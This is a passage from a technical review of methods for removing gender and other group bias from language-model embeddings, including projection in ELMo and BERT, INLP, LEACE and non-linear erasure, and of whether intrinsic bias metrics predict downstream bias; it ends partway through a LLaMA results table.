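| GloVe | 11.4 → 29.7 | 11.8 | 65.4 → 78.4 | 63.6 → 77.1 |
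| ELMo, all three layers | 6.3 → 7.9 | 11.5 | not tested | not tested |
| ELMo, first layer only | 6.3 → 36.4 | 6.2 | 59.7 → 48.4 | 52.4 → 39.1 |
| BERT, input vectors, at test time only | 20.9 → 16.7 | 20.1 | not tested | not tested |
| BERT, input vectors, during fine-tuning and testing | 20.9 → 35.4 | 16.8 | not tested | not tested |

ELMo's first layer computes a word's vector from its letters, without context, and the next two layers add context. In one test, the team ran ELMo as usual and then removed the gender direction from the output of all three layers. This helped less than removing a random direction. In another, they removed the gender direction from only the first layer's output, before ELMo computed the other two layers, and the gender score improved almost sixfold.

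The same first-layer projection worsened the results for nationality and religion. Better word lists for estimating the subspace did not restore the scores to their original level, even when the lists included the test words. Dev and colleagues suggest that the later layers may bring the bias back from context.

In BERT, the researchers projected the input vectors, which also don't depend on context. They tested only gender, because BERT splits many group names into pieces ("Kosovar" becomes "ko", "sov" and "ar"), while "he" and "she" stay whole. Projection helped only when it was also applied during fine-tuning. SNLI accuracy stayed at 90.2%.

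In the control for that last experiment, removing one random direction out of 768 lowered the score from 20.9% to 16.8%, though it should have changed almost nothing. Fine-tuning the model again may by itself change the score by several points, and the article does not report how much repeated runs differ. The gain from removing the gender direction is larger than that drop, but its exact size is uncertain.

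### A direction for every layer

If later layers can rebuild gender from context, one remedy is to remove it again after each layer. Bhardwaj, Majumder and Poria (2021), in *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT*, do this with two sentences that are identical except for 11 pairs of gendered words. They subtract the female sentence's vector from the male sentence's vector at each word position, run PCA on the differences and keep the first component, p. Then they remove p from every token's vector before computing the next layer:

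h_j = Layer_j(h_{j−1} − ⟨h_{j−1}, p_{j−1}⟩p_{j−1})

They estimate a new direction from the output of that layer and repeat the procedure up to layer 12. The order matters because each new direction describes only the gender information that remains or reappears after the earlier removals. The main gender direction in each later layer closely resembled the one in the input vectors when nothing had been removed earlier, but the resemblance dropped sharply with the removals.

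Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the method on emotion and sentiment, not on NLI. They kept BERT fixed and trained small networks to rate the intensity of an emotion in tweets, then compared the ratings for sentences like "Jasmine feels angry" and "Alan feels angry". The anger network rated the male version higher in 366 of 385 comparisons before debiasing and in 212 afterwards. Agreement with human ratings hardly changed for any of the emotions. This is encouraging, but they did not compare the method with removing a single direction at the output, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra projections were necessary.

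### Four points of intervention

Dawkins and colleagues made that comparison in 2024. (They describe their work as the first projection inside BERT, which overlooks the method of Bhardwaj and colleagues.) They took a BERT that was already fine-tuned for NLI and projected at up to four points, listed here from the output backwards:

- The final sentence vector, just before the classifier. This is essentially Sent-Debias.
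- The marker token's vector as it leaves layer 12, before the small extra layer that produces the final sentence vector.
- The vectors of all tokens as they leave layer 11.
- The attention mechanism inside layer 11. Each of its 12 attention heads computes three vectors per token (a query, a key and a value) to decide how much the token draws on the others and what it takes from them. The team found a separate gender direction for each of these 36 sets of vectors.

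Every deeper intervention includes all the ones closer to the output. At layers 11 and 12, the team removed either one direction or two.

They also varied how much of each direction to remove. Later principal components explain less of the difference between male and female sentences, so they are more likely to contain other information. Weighted projection therefore removes less of them:

h′ = h − v₁⟨h, g₁⟩g₁ − v₂⟨h, g₂⟩g₂

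Here g₁ and g₂ are the gender directions, and v₁ and v₂ are the shares of variance they explain. If v₁ is 0.6 and v₂ is 0.1, the projection leaves 40% of the first component and 90% of the second. Setting both weights to 1 gives the usual hard projection. (The article's general formula puts the weight outside the sum over directions, but its formulas for the individual layers weight each direction separately, as here.) The idea comes from *Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Dawkins, 2021), which applied it to fixed word vectors.

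### Fairness and accuracy

The team used a smaller version of the occupation test, with 10,824 pairs, and multiplied two numbers to get a fairness score:

fairness = accuracy × parity

Accuracy is the share of pairs that the model calls neutral. Parity is the share of the 164 occupations for which its answer does not depend on gender. Both are necessary. One version of BERT with projection at layer 12 had a parity of 88% but called only 11% of the pairs neutral, so it mostly gave men and women the same wrong answer. Its fairness score was 0.098.

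The table gives the best result at each depth that came with a tolerable loss of accuracy on SNLI.

| Deepest intervention | Accuracy on occupation pairs | Parity | Fairness | SNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 9.8% | 0.0375 | 88.9% |
| Sent-Debias baseline | 41.2% | 9.1% | 0.0377 | 89.0% |
| Final sentence vector | 56.1% | 22.0% | 0.123 | 84.6% |
| Layer 12 | 59.0% | 23.2% | 0.137 | 86.8% |
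| Layer 11, all tokens | 80.1% | 81.1% | 0.649 | 83.7% |
| Layer 11, with attention | 75.7% | 69.5% | 0.526 | 85.0% |

The Sent-Debias baseline changed almost nothing. The team's own version did better, so implementation details matter. The large improvement came at layer 11.

The assessment of layer 11 depends on how much accuracy one is willing to lose. Dawkins and colleagues set a limit of 5%, but accuracy falls from 0.889 to 0.837, a loss of 5.2 percentage points, or 5.8% of the original. Under a strict limit, the best layer-11 setting without attention scores only 0.32 for fairness, and projecting the attention mechanism as well becomes the best option, at 0.526. The article's summary lists 0.412 for that option, but its full results contain the higher figure. With no limit, fairness reaches 0.917, while SNLI accuracy falls to 69.7%.

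A model could also get a perfect fairness score by answering "neutral" to everything, but it would do poorly on SNLI, where only about a third of the pairs are neutral. A rough calculation suggests that a general shift toward "neutral" is not the main explanation for the improved fairness score. If the layer-11 projection turned a fixed fraction of all "entailment" and "contradiction" answers into "neutral", that fraction would have to be about 9% to lower SNLI accuracy from 88.9% to 83.7%. The same shift would raise accuracy on the occupation pairs from 38% to only 44%, whereas the actual figure was 80%. The calculation could understate the effect if the model was less confident on the occupation pairs, because a small general shift would then change more of its answers there.

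### Why the output is too late

A projection at the output removes gender from the final vector, but earlier layers may already have used gender to compute other coordinates that affect the prediction. Suppose the gender coordinate runs from −1 (female) to 1 (male), and is 0.8 for "doctor" and −1 for "woman". If layer 12 multiplies these values and stores the product, −0.8, in a different coordinate as evidence of a contradiction, removing the gender coordinate afterwards leaves this evidence intact. Removing the gender coordinate before layer 12 makes the product zero.

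This is a simplification, but attention does compare tokens through inner products, and the ELMo results fit the same explanation. But if the projection is applied too early, later layers can rebuild gender from other words. Dawkins and colleagues did not test layers before layer 11, so the best layer remains unknown.

Deeper projection also costs more accuracy. These are the average SNLI accuracies across all the settings at each depth, depending on whether the projection of the final sentence vector was weighted:

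| Deepest intervention | Hard projection of final vector | Weighted projection of final vector |
|---|---|---|
| Final sentence vector | 84.6% | 88.5% |
| Layer 12 | 81.6% | 86.5% |
| Layer 11, all tokens | 77.2% | 81.9% |
| Layer 11, with attention | 71.9% | 79.1% |

One likely reason is that the rest of the network was trained on the original vectors. Projecting at layer 11 changes every token's vector, so layer 12 receives inputs unlike those in its training. Each attention head's vectors have only 64 coordinates, so one direction makes up a larger share of the space. Dev and colleagues lost no accuracy when they projected BERT's input vectors before fine-tuning, perhaps because the later layers could adapt, though they also removed less.

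NLI sometimes depends on gender information. "A man is cooking" and "A woman is cooking" contradict each other if they describe the same scene, and a model without that information cannot detect the contradiction.

### Does intrinsic bias predict downstream bias?

If StereoSet or SEAT could predict which settings make NLI fairer, researchers could skip the downstream test. Dawkins and colleagues checked this with a corrected version of StereoSet's gender items. BERT estimates how likely one sentence is to follow another, for example "She likes to bake cookies and pies all day" after "My mother was wearing a polka dot dress". The team repeats each item with the genders swapped and adds the two preferences for the stereotype:

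s = p(stereotype) − p(anti-stereotype) + p(stereotype, swapped) − p(anti-stereotype, swapped)

If a continuation is improbable for reasons unrelated to gender, the effect of that improbability cancels out. The bias strength is the average of s over the most biased 10% of items.

Across 76 models (74 projected versions, the original BERT and the Sent-Debias baseline), the rank correlation between bias strength and NLI fairness was 0.040 (p = 0.73). If reducing intrinsic bias made NLI fairer, the correlation would be clearly negative. The version with the highest fairness score, 0.917, had a bias strength of 0.335, which is worse than the original BERT's 0.307. The version with the lowest bias strength, 0.193, had a fairness score of only 0.379.

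This is good evidence against using StereoSet to choose a layer or a weighting. It is weaker evidence about whether the two kinds of bias are related in general, because all 76 models come from one BERT model and the two tests cover different stereotypes.

The result agrees with earlier work on fixed word vectors. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues made word2vec and FastText vectors more or less biased, then used them to train hundreds of systems for detecting hate speech or working out whom a pronoun refers to. They found no correlation between WEAT and downstream bias that held across tasks and languages. They left out projection because they expected it to change WEAT superficially without affecting the task. Dawkins later tested debiased word vectors, including projected ones, on NLI, checking whether "A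 person prepared a meal" entails "He prepared a meal" more readily than "She prepared a meal". None of five intrinsic measures predicted this bias.

Part of the disagreement arises because the tests use different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, but took WEAT's words from the downstream tests. The correlations became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed close to zero for hate speech. At a WEAT score of zero, the pronoun system still showed a gap of about 0.1 in F1. Conversely, *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that an intrinsic measure that had predicted downstream bias well no longer did so (r² = 0.025) when computed on a different dataset.

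Fine-tuning may weaken the relationship further. Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin (2024) compared eight small language models in *The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings in Bias Evaluation and Debiasing*. The correlations between intrinsic bias and bias in NLI ranged from −0.02 to 0.19 after fine-tuning, and from 0.35 to 0.44 when the models learned the task from examples in the prompt. With eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so this difference is only suggestive.

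Prompting also left the pattern of bias largely in place in much larger models. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) measured bias before and after prompting by how much more often a model picks an occupation when the pronoun is "he" than when it is "she". In four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the correlation between the two sets of scores was at least 0.94. These correlations are across occupations within each model, so they show that a model that links nurses with women still does so after prompting. They do not show that a model with a lower overall score before prompting will be the fairer one afterwards. The average bias can also change a lot while the pattern stays the same, as in Llama 3 70B, where it fell from 22% to 10%.

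Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, got a different result from a comparison of eight recent models. The models guessed the social status of people with certain Chilean surnames, then scored otherwise identical applicants. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames a probability of high status 62 percentage points higher than common ones, but its scores for applicants hardly differed. The correlation between how strongly models associated surnames with status and how biased their decisions were was 0.201 (p = 0.633). Eight models are too few to rule out a real relationship, but the individual cases show that a strong association need not affect a decision when the model has better evidence.

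In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of deliberately reducing intrinsic bias, which correlations cannot show. They retrained three language models to give stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers equal probability, then fine-tuned them to predict income, employment and credit risk. Of 27 measures of the gap between men and women, 23 improved, though often only slightly. In Llama 3.1, the retraining shrank the intrinsic gap by 89%, from 0.560 to 0.059, but the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to have a high income fell only from 0.308 to 0.303.

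## What a classifier can still recover after projection

Downstream tests show how a model behaves after projection, but not what information its vectors still contain. A more direct test is to train a classifier to guess the removed attribute from the projected vectors. If the classifier succeeds, a hiring system trained on biased decisions could use the same information. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) ran this test on debiased word vectors in *Lipstick on a Pig* and found that most of the gender information was still there.

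### Stereotyped words still cluster together

Gonen and Goldberg compared the word2vec vectors of Bolukbasi and colleagues before and after Hard-Debias. They left out openly gendered words such as "mother" and scored the remaining 26,189 by how far their original vectors leaned towards "he" or "she". They then took the 500 words that leaned most towards each, such as "burly" and "petite", and split their debiased vectors into two clusters using k-means, an algorithm that received no information about gender. The clusters matched the words' original bias 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original vectors.

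After debiasing, a classifier trained on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words could still predict the direction of the original bias in the other 4,000 with 88.88% accuracy, compared with 98.25% before debiasing.

A classifier can still recover gender associations because projection barely changes the distances between most words. After Hard-Debias, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A hiring system could therefore learn to favour one group of stereotyped words over another without using any explicitly gendered word.

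Both tests use the most strongly biased words, so a classifier would probably do worse on ordinary vocabulary. The classifier was also non-linear, so it could draw a curved boundary between the groups, but the clustering result shows that a linear classifier could have done well too. K-means assigns each vector to the nearer of two centres, so the boundary between the clusters is flat, and a linear classifier with that boundary would also classify 92.5% of the 1,000 words correctly.

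### Why PCA can miss predictive directions

Hard-Debias estimates its direction from pairs like he/she, without using words like "nurse". PCA can miss group information even in the vectors it is given, because it ranks directions by variance rather than by how well they predict the group.

Suppose two pairs of sentences have these vectors after centring:

| Pair | Male sentence | Female sentence |
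|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 1) | (−3, −1) |
| Second | (−3, 1) | (3, −1) |

The first coordinate is large but useless for guessing gender, since it is positive for the male sentence in one pair and negative in the other. The second coordinate is small but always identifies the gender. The sum of squares is 36 along the first coordinate and 4 along the second, so PCA with k = 1 removes the first. A classifier can then separate the sentences by gender perfectly using the second.

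The difference between the group means would have been a better guide here. The male mean is (0, 1) and the female mean is (0, −1), so they differ only in the second coordinate.

### INLP: removing what a classifier uses

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let a classifier choose the directions. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), needs vectors labelled by group instead of matched pairs. For two groups, it works as follows:

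1. Train a linear classifier to predict the group. The classifier scores each vector as ⟨x, w⟩ + b, so it uses only the component of x along its weight vector w.
2. Project every vector onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors for which ⟨x, w⟩ = 0. The formula is x′ = x − ⟨x, w⟩w / ‖w‖².
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, and repeat until its accuracy is no better than always guessing the more common group.

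After the projection, the first classifier can no longer tell the groups apart, but a new classifier trained on the projected embeddings may still find a difference. If the first classifier's weight vector w is not parallel to the difference between the group means, part of that difference survives the projection. Each round of training and projection removes one more direction.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP) on GloVe vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%, and the two groups no longer formed separate clusters. Removing learned directions worked much better than removing directions taken from word pairs. A linear classifier was right 54.4% of the time after ten rounds of INLP, but 80.7% of the time when the ten differences between Bolukbasi and colleagues' word pairs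 were removed instead.

Some gender information survived all 35 rounds. The share of a profession's neighbours that had originally leaned male or female still correlated at 0.734 with the profession's own original bias, compared with 0.852 before INLP. A small neural network also predicted a word's former bias with 85.0% accuracy. The type of non-linear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance on the same vectors, so one classifier's failure is weak evidence that the information is gone.

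### Predicting occupations from biographies

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested INLP on a more realistic task, predicting a person's profession from a short online biography. They used a dataset that De-Arteaga and colleagues had collected of 393,423 biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions.

They adjusted the loop for this task by training the gender classifier in each round on biographies from a single profession, chosen at random. They did this because gender may be easy to predict among nurses alone even if it is hard to predict across all the biographies. After the last round, they retrained the profession classifier on the projected vectors.

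The measure of bias is the gap between how often the classifier recognises female and male members of each profession. If it correctly labels 90% of female nurses and 70% of male nurses, the gap for nurses is 0.2. The table gives the root mean square of these gaps over all professions.

| Representation | Rounds of INLP | Profession accuracy | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 100 | 78.2% → 80.1% | 0.203 → 0.124 |
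| FastText word vectors | 150 | 78.1% → 73.0% | 0.184 → 0.089 |
| BERT | 300 | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 |

With BERT, INLP halved the gap but lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. The correlation between the gap and the percentage of women in each profession also fell, from 0.883 to 0.470.

INLP seems to have done better than deleting gendered words from the text. De-Arteaga and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.71 for sums of word vectors after removing names and pronouns. INLP lowered it to 0.425 with the names and pronouns still in the text.

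Still, 300 rounds can remove up to 300 of BERT's 768 dimensions, which is a lot for one attribute with two values. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that one projection could be enough. Removing only the direction between the two group means from word vectors made gender about as hard for linear classifiers to recover as 35 rounds of INLP did, and changed words' nearest neighbours less. INLP got better WEAT scores, but most of its effects appeared after linear classifiers could no longer recover gender. Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore doubt that the extra rounds were removing subtler forms of gender bias.

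### When can no linear classifier succeed?

A theorem explains why one direction can be enough. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that the following three statements are equivalent, where X is the embedding and Z is the group label written as zeros and ones:

- No linear predictor of Z from X has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, whichever convex loss one uses.
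- Every group has the same mean embedding.
- Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with Z.

The loss is the penalty for a wrong or overconfident prediction. It is convex if the average penalty for several predictions is never less than the penalty for their average. Logistic regression, for example, uses a convex loss.

Equal group means are enough to prevent any linear predictor from doing better than the best constant guess. Because the loss is convex, replacing each embedding with its group's mean cannot increase a linear predictor's expected loss. If the means are all equal, the predictor then receives the same input every time, so its output is a constant guess with an expected loss no larger than the predictor's original loss.

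A linear classifier can still beat a constant guess on accuracy after projection, because the theorem covers convex losses and accuracy is not one. The theorem is often summarised as "no linear classifier can beat a constant guess", which is slightly too strong. Suppose one group has the values −2, 1 and 1, and the other has 2, −1 and −1. Both means are zero, so logistic regression learns nothing, but the rule "positive means the first group" is right in four cases out of six, while a constant guess is right in three. The theorem also holds exactly only for the data used to compute the means, since the groups' means may differ slightly in new data.

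### The LEACE eraser

Many transformations give the groups equal means, including one that turns every vector into zero. Belrose and colleagues derived the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance they move. They call it least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE:

x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Reading from right to left, each factor does the following:

- **x − μ** subtracts the mean of all the embeddings.
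- **W** whitens the result, which means that it rescales the space so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two directions are correlated. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, W is Σ^(−1/2).
- **P** keeps only the part of the whitened vector that is linearly related to the group. It is the orthogonal projection onto the subspace spanned by WΣ_XZ, where Σ_XZ lists the covariance of each coordinate with each group label.
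- **W⁺** reverses the whitening, which returns that part to the original scale. (It is the ordinary inverse of W if the embeddings vary in every direction, and a substitute called the pseudoinverse if they do not.)

Subtracting the result from x removes the group information. With two groups, P has one dimension, and the formula becomes

x′ = x − c · ⟨Σ⁻¹c, x − μ⟩ / ⟨Σ⁻¹c, c⟩

where c lists the covariances between the coordinates and the group. The vector c is parallel to the difference between the group means. Orthogonal projection also moves each vector along c, but it decides how far using c in place of Σ⁻¹c. It therefore ignores correlations between coordinates, which LEACE takes into account.

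Belrose and colleagues give an example with two coordinates, in which the group is coded as 1 or −1. The first coordinate is also 1 or −1 and is independent of the group. The second is the sum of the first coordinate and the group code.

| Group | Original vector | After orthogonal projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
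| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Only the second coordinate covaries with the group, so c = (0, 1). Orthogonal projection sets this coordinate to zero. This moves two vectors by a distance of 2 each and leaves the others in place, so the average squared distance moved is 2.

For LEACE, the variances are 1 and 2 and the covariance between the coordinates is 1, which gives Σ⁻¹c = (−1, 1). The formula then subtracts x₂ − x₁, which equals the group label, from the second coordinate and keeps the rest of that coordinate. Both versions remove every trace of the group, but LEACE moves each vector by 1, so the average squared distance is 1, half as much as before.

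The smaller change helps classifiers and network layers that were trained on the original vectors and are not retrained. But after LEACE, the second coordinate in the example is only a copy of the first, so a newly trained classifier gains nothing from it. More generally, He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that projections which remove the same direction lead to identical predictions if an unregularised linear model is fully retrained afterwards.

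Belrose and colleagues tested this second case by removing part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models, without retraining them. In the smallest model, Pythia 160M, LEACE raised the prediction loss from 0.90 to 2.79 bits per byte of text. An orthogonal method called SAL raised it to 3.53, while removing random directions raised it only to 0.99. SAL also skips the centring step, so its orthogonal projection may not explain the whole difference from LEACE.

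### LEACE on the biographies

Belrose and colleagues also applied LEACE to BERT embeddings of the biographies. A newly trained linear classifier could then predict gender no better than chance. LEACE achieved this with a small change to the vectors, but INLP did not.

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) introduced R-LACE, which treats erasure as a game between a linear classifier trained to predict the group and a projection of limited rank chosen to make the classifier's loss as large as possible. To make the search easier, R-LACE lets the projection remove directions partially until it reaches a solution.

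LEACE reduced the accuracy of profession predictions only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the gap between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But retraining the profession classifier on the erased embeddings raised the gap back to 0.158 and accuracy to 78.1%. A classifier can learn to treat men and women differently even when their mean embeddings are equal. This also supports the concern from the Bias Bench results that fine-tuning after debiasing may restore some of the bias.

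INLP's smaller gap of 0.095 came from a retrained classifier, so it should be compared with 0.158, not 0.084. INLP may have done better because it removed gender within individual professions, whereas LEACE equalised the means only over the whole dataset. INLP also removed many more directions.

### How much else disappears?

Removing extra directions can delete useful information. In another experiment on BERT, Belrose and colleagues removed the distinction between 18 parts of speech. LEACE needed to remove 17 dimensions. INLP had removed 360 after 20 rounds, but a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

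Removing this many dimensions also makes experiments harder to interpret. INLP hurt BERT's word predictions most at layer 6, and LEACE at layer 11. Researchers use such experiments to find where a model relies on grammar, so those using only INLP might have picked the wrong layer.

Kresin and colleagues' results on word vectors also suggest removing only a few directions. But in one puzzling case, removing many seemed to help. After 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe, similarity scores from the vectors matched human judgments more closely, and the correlation on SimLex-999, a standard test, rose from 0.373 to 0.489. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that many words have a large gender component that people ignore when they judge similarity, but they did not test this.

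### Non-linear classifiers

Giving the groups equal means protects only against linear classifiers. Suppose one group has the values −1 and 1 and the other has −3 and 3. Both means are zero, so LEACE changes nothing, but a classifier that uses absolute values can still separate the groups perfectly.

He and colleagues measured how much difference this makes, using four image models' embeddings of face photographs. They removed attributes such as high cheekbones with LEACE and then trained new classifiers to recover them. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random face with the attribute above a random face without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Depending on the image model, linear classifiers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, and small neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903. The experiment did not involve text, but the gap is consistent with the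 85.0% that a neural network achieved on word vectors after INLP.

Some researchers have tried to close this gap with kernels, which Vargas and Cotterell also used to test the gender subspace. These methods remove the attribute linearly from the kernel's features. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this protects only against classifiers that are linear in the same features. A classifier that uses other features, or combines these non-linearly, may still recover the attribute.

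Obliviator trains a series of small neural networks to make the vectors statistically independent of the attribute. It measures dependence with HSIC, which, given a suitable kernel, is zero only if there is no relationship, linear or otherwise. It also aims to keep the new vectors closely related to the old ones and, if labels are available, to the task.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, also use HSIC to remove the attribute, but have a different way of preserving everything else. They train one network to turn the embedding x into a new vector z, and a second to reconstruct x from z and the person's gender. Since the second network receives the gender separately, z does not need to contain it. The training minimises

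reconstruction error + λ × HSIC(z, gender)

where λ sets the balance between the two aims. These are the results on the biographies:

| Model | Accuracy at guessing gender | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | 56% to 61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56% to 65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 57% | about 76% | 50% to 70% |
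| LLaMA 3.2 1B | about 63% | about 81% | 66% to 74% |

Simai and colleagues describe 56% as roughly chance for BERT. The profession accuracy of 74% is similar to the 75.2% that INLP achieved with BERT, although INLP protects only against linear classifiers. This suggests that non-linear erasure need not reduce accuracy much more than linear erasure does, though the two experiments may differ in other ways.

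The method guarantees that z contains no gender information and keeps everything else only if the reconstruction is perfect and z is fully independent of gender. Training on a finite sample may not meet these conditions. In an ordinary experiment, researchers can only report that the classifiers they tried did not recover gender from z.

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that reliably blocking every non-linear classifier without damaging the vectors requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, a vector could contain the attribute in encrypted form, where an eraser could not find it. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) describes the problem as largely open.

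### When the attribute and the task are correlated

The guarantee of Simai and colleagues also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of gender, but in the biographies occupation is not. Most nurses are women, so a vector that identifies someone as a nurse is also evidence about gender. No eraser can keep the information about occupation and completely remove the information about gender. In a simulation by Simai and colleagues, small departures from independence did only slight damage.

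Ravfogel and colleagues found that removing dialect information with INLP reduced accuracy more when dialect was more strongly correlated with sentiment. They trained a classifier to tell happy tweets from sad ones, using African American English and Standard American English as proxies for race. When each dialect made up half of the happy tweets, INLP lowered the gap between the dialects from 0.19 to 0.16 and accuracy from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English, the gap fell from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. In the second case, the original classifier probably owed much of its accuracy to dialect.

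He and colleagues proved that when the task and the attribute are correlated, linear erasure cannot equalise the group means both overall and within each task category without removing all linear information about the task.

Suppose half of the women in a dataset are nurses but only 10% of the men are, and a linear score is 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else. The women's average score is 0.5 and the men's is 0.1, so the score helps predict gender. LEACE must make these averages equal. It could subtract 0.4 from every woman's score, but then female nurses would score 0.6 and male nurses 1. The score would now predict gender among nurses, which it did not before, and female nurses would be harder to recognise as nurses.

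He and colleagues observed this effect in 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, a common treatment. LEACE lowered a linear classifier's detection score from 0.907 to 0.731, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones.

They therefore proposed a version of LEACE that equalises the means separately within each task category. On the X-rays, it kept the detection score at 0.865. In the nursing example, it would remove gender differences among nurses and among non-nurses, but a classifier could still infer from the vector that a nurse is more likely to be a woman. This version seems better for a recruiter who compares nurses only with other nurses. A company that wants its system to recommend nursing jobs equally often to men and women would need equal means overall.

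*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) introduces a method that equalises the overall means while keeping the covariance between the embedding and the task. He and colleagues showed that this method cannot avoid the conflict either, because an embedding that keeps this covariance must still reveal the attribute within at least one task category.

He and colleagues also tested the version that works within categories on 85 pairs of facial attributes, most of them only weakly correlated. It helped mainly with the strongly correlated pairs, and the overall improvement was not statistically significant. It also failed to stop non-linear classifiers from recovering the removed information. Among X-rays with the same diagnosis, the strongest classifiers detected the hidden chest tube with a score of 0.767, almost the same as the 0.771 after ordinary LEACE.

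## Tests on language models with billions of parameters

Most of the experiments so far used BERT, GPT-2 and similar models, which have at most a few hundred million parameters. Two recent studies tried the same projections on the 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 3.2 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Cohere's multilingual Aya Expanse. Both models are still small by current standards. They also generate text one token at a time, which changes what a projection does.

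### What a projection changes in a generative model

People usually fine-tune BERT with a classifier on top, which lets the network adapt to projected vectors. They mostly prompt generative models without fine-tuning them. As in GPT-2, these models predict the next token from the final vector h, so projecting h changes the text they generate.

Suppose a language model scores "she" and "he" as the next word after "My sister said that". The difference between their scores is the inner product of h with the difference between the two words' stored vectors. Let h be (1.5, 0.4) and the difference between the vectors be (2, 0.5), where the first coordinate is gender. "She" then scores 3.2 higher, which makes it about 25 times as likely as "he". Removing the gender coordinate from h reduces the gap to 0.2, which makes "she" only 1.2 times as likely. If the model chose between only these two words,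 it would now pick "he" about 45% of the time. StereoSet's language-modelling score would not detect this error, because it only compares sensible words with absurd ones.

Estimating the subspace also works differently in a generative model, because the model reads from left to right and a token's vector depends only on the text up to that point. In "The people leaving the church sang" and "The people leaving the mosque sang", the first four words have identical vectors. Only the last two words can contribute to the difference between the sentence averages, whereas in BERT all six can. Sentences in which the group word comes early will therefore tend to have more influence on the subspace.

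LLaMA's tokenizer keeps "he" and "she" whole but splits many words for races and religions into several tokens. If it splits "synagogue" into three pieces, the model computes the vector for the first piece without using the other two, so that vector may not represent a synagogue at all, but it still counts towards the sentence average.

### A comparison of seven models

Drechsel and Herbold ran the Bias Bench tests on DistilBERT, two sizes of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and two versions of LLaMA 3.2, the plain model and one with extra training to follow instructions. They tested Sent-Debias and INLP for gender, race and religion, but R-LACE and LEACE only for gender. They did not run data augmentation or dropout on LLaMA because the additional training would have taken too much computation.

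Their own method, GRADIEND, changes the model's parameters instead of its vectors. It starts from gradients, which measure how a small change to each parameter would affect the model's error on one prediction, such as "she" in a sentence about Alice. A small network learns to compress these gradients into a single number, near 1 for one gender and −1 for the other. It also learns to expand that number into a change to the parameters that evens out the model's predictions between genders.

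Bias Bench gave one figure per test. Drechsel and Herbold instead resampled the test data 1,000 times and reported the average with a 95% confidence interval. This shows how uncertain the scores are, but it also inflates small SEAT scores. SEAT averages use the absolute value of each effect, so random errors in either direction push the average up. GPT-2's average SEAT score for gender is 0.113 when calculated once from the full data and 0.24 after resampling.

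For GLUE and SuperGLUE, a harder set of eight language tasks, the smaller models were fine-tuned, but LLaMA was tested from prompts alone. LLaMA therefore scores much lower than the smaller models on GLUE, and the scores are not comparable. The advantage of testing from prompts is that there is no fine-tuning to repair damage from a projection before the test.

### Gender in LLaMA

These are the results for the plain model. The targets are 50% for the stereotype score and zero for SEAT, and higher is better in the last three columns.

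| Method | Stereotype score | SEAT | Language-modelling score | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.44 | 0.93 | 92.42 | 45.86 | 54.46 |
| Sent-Debias | 66.53 | 0.61 | 92.46 | 47.18 | 54.12 |
| INLP | 66.61 | 0.70 | 91.95 | 45.73 | 49.57 |
| R-LACE | 69.74 | 0.93 | 92.47 | 46.03 | 42.97 |
| LEACE | 69.47 | 0.92 | 92.47 | 46.17 | 42.93 |
| GRADIEND | 69.21 | 0.67 | 92.18 | 46.88 | 50.97 |
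| GRADIEND and INLP | 60.03 | 0.61 | 91.53 | 46.88 | 45.49 |

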